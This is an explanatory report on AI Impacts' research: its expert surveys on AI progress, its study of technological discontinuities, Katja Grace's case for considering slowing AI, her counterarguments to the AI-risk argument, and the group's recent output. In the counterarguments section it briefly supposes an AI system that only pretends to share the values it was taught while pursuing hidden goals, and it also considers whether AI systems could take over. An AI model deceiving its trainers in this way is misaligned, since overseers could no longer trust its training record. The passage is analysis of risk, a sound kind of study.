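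A commenter on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a forum copy of Levermore's post, was harsher about the 2022 edition. Respondents had put several tasks about five years away that ChatGPT could do within months, and at least one that AI could already do. The survey team had kept every old task, whether or not they thought AI had achieved it, so that results could be compared. Respondents may reasonably have assumed that if they were asked when AI would be able to do a task, it couldn't do it yet. This could explain a few strange answers, but it also makes the task dates a poor guide to what AI could do at the time of the survey.

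Three years on, the largest surprise in the 2023 forecasts is in mathematics. Of the 39 tasks, respondents expected AI to take longest to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, and gave it a 50% chance of doing so by 2050. In November 2026, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems. The survey's wording requires the system to solve a problem from a list "without more input from humans", so whether the proof strictly counts depends on how much people guided the work. A 50% chance by 2050 also implies some chance by 2026, though respondents expected a much longer wait.

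Respondents expected that AI would need 22 years to be able to routinely choose and prove theorems fit for top journals. A single famous proof would not be enough to show that AI had reached that point.

The surprise in mathematics also doesn't carry over directly to HLMI, which requires machines to be better than human workers at every task, including physical ones. Respondents gave a 50% chance that a machine could install the wiring in a new home by 2040, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not bring that date forward.

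Another group of experts underestimated progress in software. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI to solve 33% of a set of very hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one version of the set soon after the survey closed.

### Public use and the fourth survey

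The surveys have had a large audience. According to AI Impacts, the first was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017. The Economist cited the 2022 edition in an article on how generative models could go wrong, and The New York Times cited it in at least five pieces in 2023. One of these, by David Wallace-Wells, had the headline "A.I. Is Being Built by People Who Think It Might Destroy Us". The headline fits the 48% of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance better than the 25% who gave it no chance.

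The results of the fourth survey, from 2024, were still not out at the end of October 2025. Grace had said in July that they "should be out soon", in reply to a forum post asking for newer figures than those of 2023, AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025).

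## The other research

AI Impacts first published its study of sudden jumps in technology in February 2015, before the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) existed. It made the last substantial update in April 2020, a few months after SFF's first grant. Its work on whether people can hold back a technology, and on how good the arguments about AI's dangers are, mostly dates from 2022 to 2024.

### Sudden jumps in past technology

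A sudden leap in AI would probably be more dangerous than gradual progress, because power could shift quickly and people would have less warning. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) examined how often other technologies had leapt ahead, which gives a starting estimate of how likely a leap is in AI.

AI Impacts measured each jump in years. Suppose a record has been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. If a new machine takes it to 800, it has added 200 units, or a hundred years of progress at the old rate. Five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts called a jump "large" if it was at least a hundred years, and "robust" if a researcher judged that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to fall well outside it. That judgement is subjective, and only 14 of the 39 large jumps were considered robust.

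The researchers examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from ship size to computer chess. Twelve trends had at least one large, robust jump. Ten events caused all of these jumps.

| Event | Year | What jumped | Size in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| SS Great Eastern | 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
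| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power by weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of crossing with a weapon | about 500 |
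| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 | 1987 | Warmest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Nuclear weapons had the largest jump. Over roughly a thousand years, chemical explosives went from about half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to about twice as powerful, according to Grace (2020). Their power therefore doubled about every 500 years. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, another eleven doublings, which would have taken about 5,600 years at the old rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump at around 7,000 years of earlier progress based on data on individual explosives, and at more than 3,000 years under other ways of drawing the earlier trend.

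The jump disappears when measured by cost. In 2014 dollars, building one more atomic bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, and the average cost, including the Manhattan Project, was about $111,000. A ton of TNT cost about $10,500 in 1920. The comparison is rough, since the TNT figure leaves out the rest of the bomb, but it doesn't suggest that nuclear weapons suddenly made explosions cheaper.

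Writers on AI often use nuclear weapons as an analogy for a sudden leap. In *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, Grace (2015) pointed out that the analogy is really about how quickly a single nuclear pile goes from almost inert to extremely reactive.

The choice of curve can matter as much as the choice of measure. The Great Eastern, a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it, was 400 years early on a linear or exponential trend in ship size. But British warships had been growing along a curve that would reach infinity at a finite date, and on that curve the Great Eastern was only 11 or 13 years early.

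Some jumps happened when gradual progress crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they couldn't set a record for crossing the Atlantic non-stop until one could fly the whole distance. By then they were about four times as fast as the liner that held the record. Grace thinks someone watching the trends could have predicted the similar jump from missiles.

She also noticed that 15 of the 38 trends changed pace sharply at some point, and in 14 of those, a change coincided with a jump. If the link is real, a jump is a sign that further fast progress is coming. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

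The study has little direct evidence on AI. Chess programs and image recognition had no jump of even ten years, but the trend for image recognition was based on only the two years of data before AlexNet, the neural network that did unusually well in a 2012 contest.

The study also doesn't show how often an ordinary technology jumps, because AI Impacts was looking for jumps. It started from around ninety suggestions, many from a bounty and from questions on Facebook and Quora, and about fifty were still unfinished or untouched (AI Impacts, 2019). AI Impacts therefore treats its figure of 32% of trends as an upper bound at best. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately counts 12 big jumps among 50 technologies. Assuming that a third of those jumps would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, it estimates a rate of 8%, which it says may still be too high.

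The work changed Grace's mind, and by 2020 she thought jumps in progress were more common than she had believed, but still not very common. AI Impacts' earlier *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* had called jumps of more than ten years rare, with about five verified examples, and had found the arguments that AI would be an exception unconvincing, though "not decisively so".

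### Holding a technology back

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argued that many people who feared advanced AI had dismissed slowing it down as impossible without giving the idea much thought. The essay, published on 22 December, lists valuable technologies that caution has delayed, including nuclear energy, human cloning and some vaccines. The American drug regulator banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, even though the disease killed 500,000 people a year.

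The main objection is that AI development is an arms race, so if careful developers slow down, reckless ones will win. Grace replies that people race only if the prize is worth having, and she uses a simple game to show this. Two players each decide whether to build a weapon. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten from the other. In this version, both should always build. She then adds a chance that building destroys everything, which costs each player ten units. If the chance is 50%, a player can expect these results on average:

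| | The other builds | The other holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Player builds | −6 | −1 |
| Player holds back | −10 | 0 |

The best choice is now to do whatever the other player does. If both hold back, neither gains by changing course.

With these payoffs, building is always best when the chance of destruction is below 45%, and never best when it is above 90%. At the surveys' median chance of extinction, 5% to 10%, this would be an ordinary arms race. But in the game, the destruction of everything is no worse than losing the race. If destruction means losing 100 units instead of ten, building alone stops being worthwhile at a chance of about 8%. Grace says her numbers are made up, and her argument depends only on the weaker conclusion that a race is not inevitable.

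She also built a more detailed model in which each side divides its effort between safety and speed. In one example, unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing doom, the opponent spends nothing on safety, and half of one side's safety work also benefits the other. Putting everything into safety is still the best strategy in the model, because it takes the opponent halfway to a safe system. This result depends on the opponent using the research, as a sceptical friend points out in a dialogue in the essay.

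Grace tentatively concludes that some efforts to slow AI would be good, but she mainly wants people to consider them. She thanks 28 people for discussion or encouragement, including Jaan Tallinn, Andrew Critch and Oliver Habryka, who have all had roles in SFF. Her funders and evaluators therefore knew about her ideas from more than an application form, though the thanks don't show that they agreed with her.

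AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looked more closely at cases like those on her list. It searched for technologies that someone could have profited from but left alone out of concern for harm to others. Jeffrey Heninger, then a researcher at AI Impacts, studied three cases, which a colleague summarised in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*:

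- Geoengineering could limit global warming, with benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion. Climate scientists and activists have prevented most research on it, and opponents then cite the lack of research as a reason not to proceed.
- Safety rules made nuclear plants in the United States about ten times as expensive to build. Because companies built fewer of them, they also had less chance to learn how to do it cheaply.
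- In human challenge trials, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but review boards get the blame for a trial that goes wrong and little credit for one that goes well.

The dollar figures are very rough. The summary lists the annual cost of avoiding nuclear power as up to tens of billions of dollars in some countries, while the table in AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists $1 billion to $10 billion. A more serious problem is that the figures mostly measure benefits to society. A drug company might have earned little extra from releasing a vaccine earlier, so it may have had little incentive to do so. The summary gives this as the biggest reason to doubt the cases. Heninger also studied only technologies that people held back, so his work shows that restraint is possible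 but not how often it succeeds.

AI may be harder to restrain than any of the three. Inspectors can recognise a nuclear plant early in its construction, but a data centre training a dangerous AI system may look like one updating a search engine. The harm from nuclear waste also grows with the number of plants, while a single AI system might endanger everyone. So rules as effective as those for nuclear power could still fail.

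### Arguments on both sides

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) lists reasons to doubt that AI threatens humanity. It divides the usual argument into three steps: very capable AI systems will pursue goals, those goals will be bad for people, and the systems will be powerful enough to get their way. Grace published the essay four months before she argued for considering a slowdown. AI Impacts posted it on its blog in October under the description "Sixteen weaknesses in the classic argument for AI risk."

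She disputes the first step, arguing that a system can be useful without pursuing a goal relentlessly. For example, a machine with a huge number of simple reflexes might tidy a house well without ever looking for new ways to make houses tidier.

Against the second, Grace argues that AI may learn human values closely enough. Programs that learn from photographs rarely draw a face without a nose, so programs that learn from human behaviour may not miss an important value either. She admits that a system might understand its situation and only pretend to share the values it was taught. Its real goals could then be almost anything, and a good record in training would be little evidence of what they were.

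Grace thinks the third step confuses a clever individual with a society. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. An AI somewhat cleverer than von Neumann shouldn't be able to outdo a whole civilisation either. This is a good reason to doubt that one such system could quickly take over, but a weaker one if there are millions of them. Grace accepts that AI systems would probably be better than people at sharing information and coordinating.

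She also applies the whole argument to corporations, which pursue goals, don't fully share human values and can do more than any individual. Corporations haven't destroyed humanity, so anyone making the argument needs to explain why AI would be different. She concludes that the risk is "a reasonable concern", but doesn't see how anyone could think disaster is overwhelmingly likely.

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, answered her point by point. They argue that earlier writing had already dealt with some of her objections and that stating the argument slightly differently removes the rest. Even if they are right, they concede with the second claim that the version she criticised needed repair.

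AI Impacts returned to the subject on 13 August 2024 with *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024). The paper briefly summarises each argument, gives some counterarguments and, for most of the arguments, names people who have spoken favourably about them. The corporation objection appears again beside the first argument. The last argument is based on expert opinion, with AI Impacts' own 2023 survey as evidence, but Grace and Young immediately add that no such group of experts has shown skill at forecasting speculative events more than five years ahead. The treatment is less balanced elsewhere. The argument about competition between AI systems has only one brief counterargument, and optimistic views appear only as replies.

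Grace and Young also tested the arguments on about 570 members of the American public, 500 of them in the main poll. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?*, published that September, Grace describes how people estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similar, read one of the ten arguments or a control text, and then estimated it again. She calls the poll "small and scrappy" and found the results very confusing.

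### Recent output and staff

AI Impacts has published little since 2024. It put ten new posts on its blog between mid-May and December 2024, but only one in 2025, Grace's FAQ on the survey methods, and none in 2026 up to 12 May. Heninger wrote six of the ten, so his departure explains much of the drop. The journal version of the 2023 survey paper, which isn't on the blog, also came out in 2025.

Grace was still the only researcher at AI Impacts in late November 2026. The project listed two support staff with her, but one of them, Jimmy Rintjema, is a freelance contractor, so it may have only two employees.

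SFF doesn't explain in its announcements what its evaluators expected from such a small team in 2026. The outside critics of the jumps study and of Grace's counterarguments assess the research, not whether AI Impacts uses its money well.

AI Impacts tells donors that further money mainly pays for operating costs, a summer internship programme and more researchers, and sometimes for workshops, conferences or contract work such as data collection. But in June 2026 the appeal still described the project as "not fully funded through 2023". Its list of uses probably dates from when AI Impacts had several researchers and planned to hire more.
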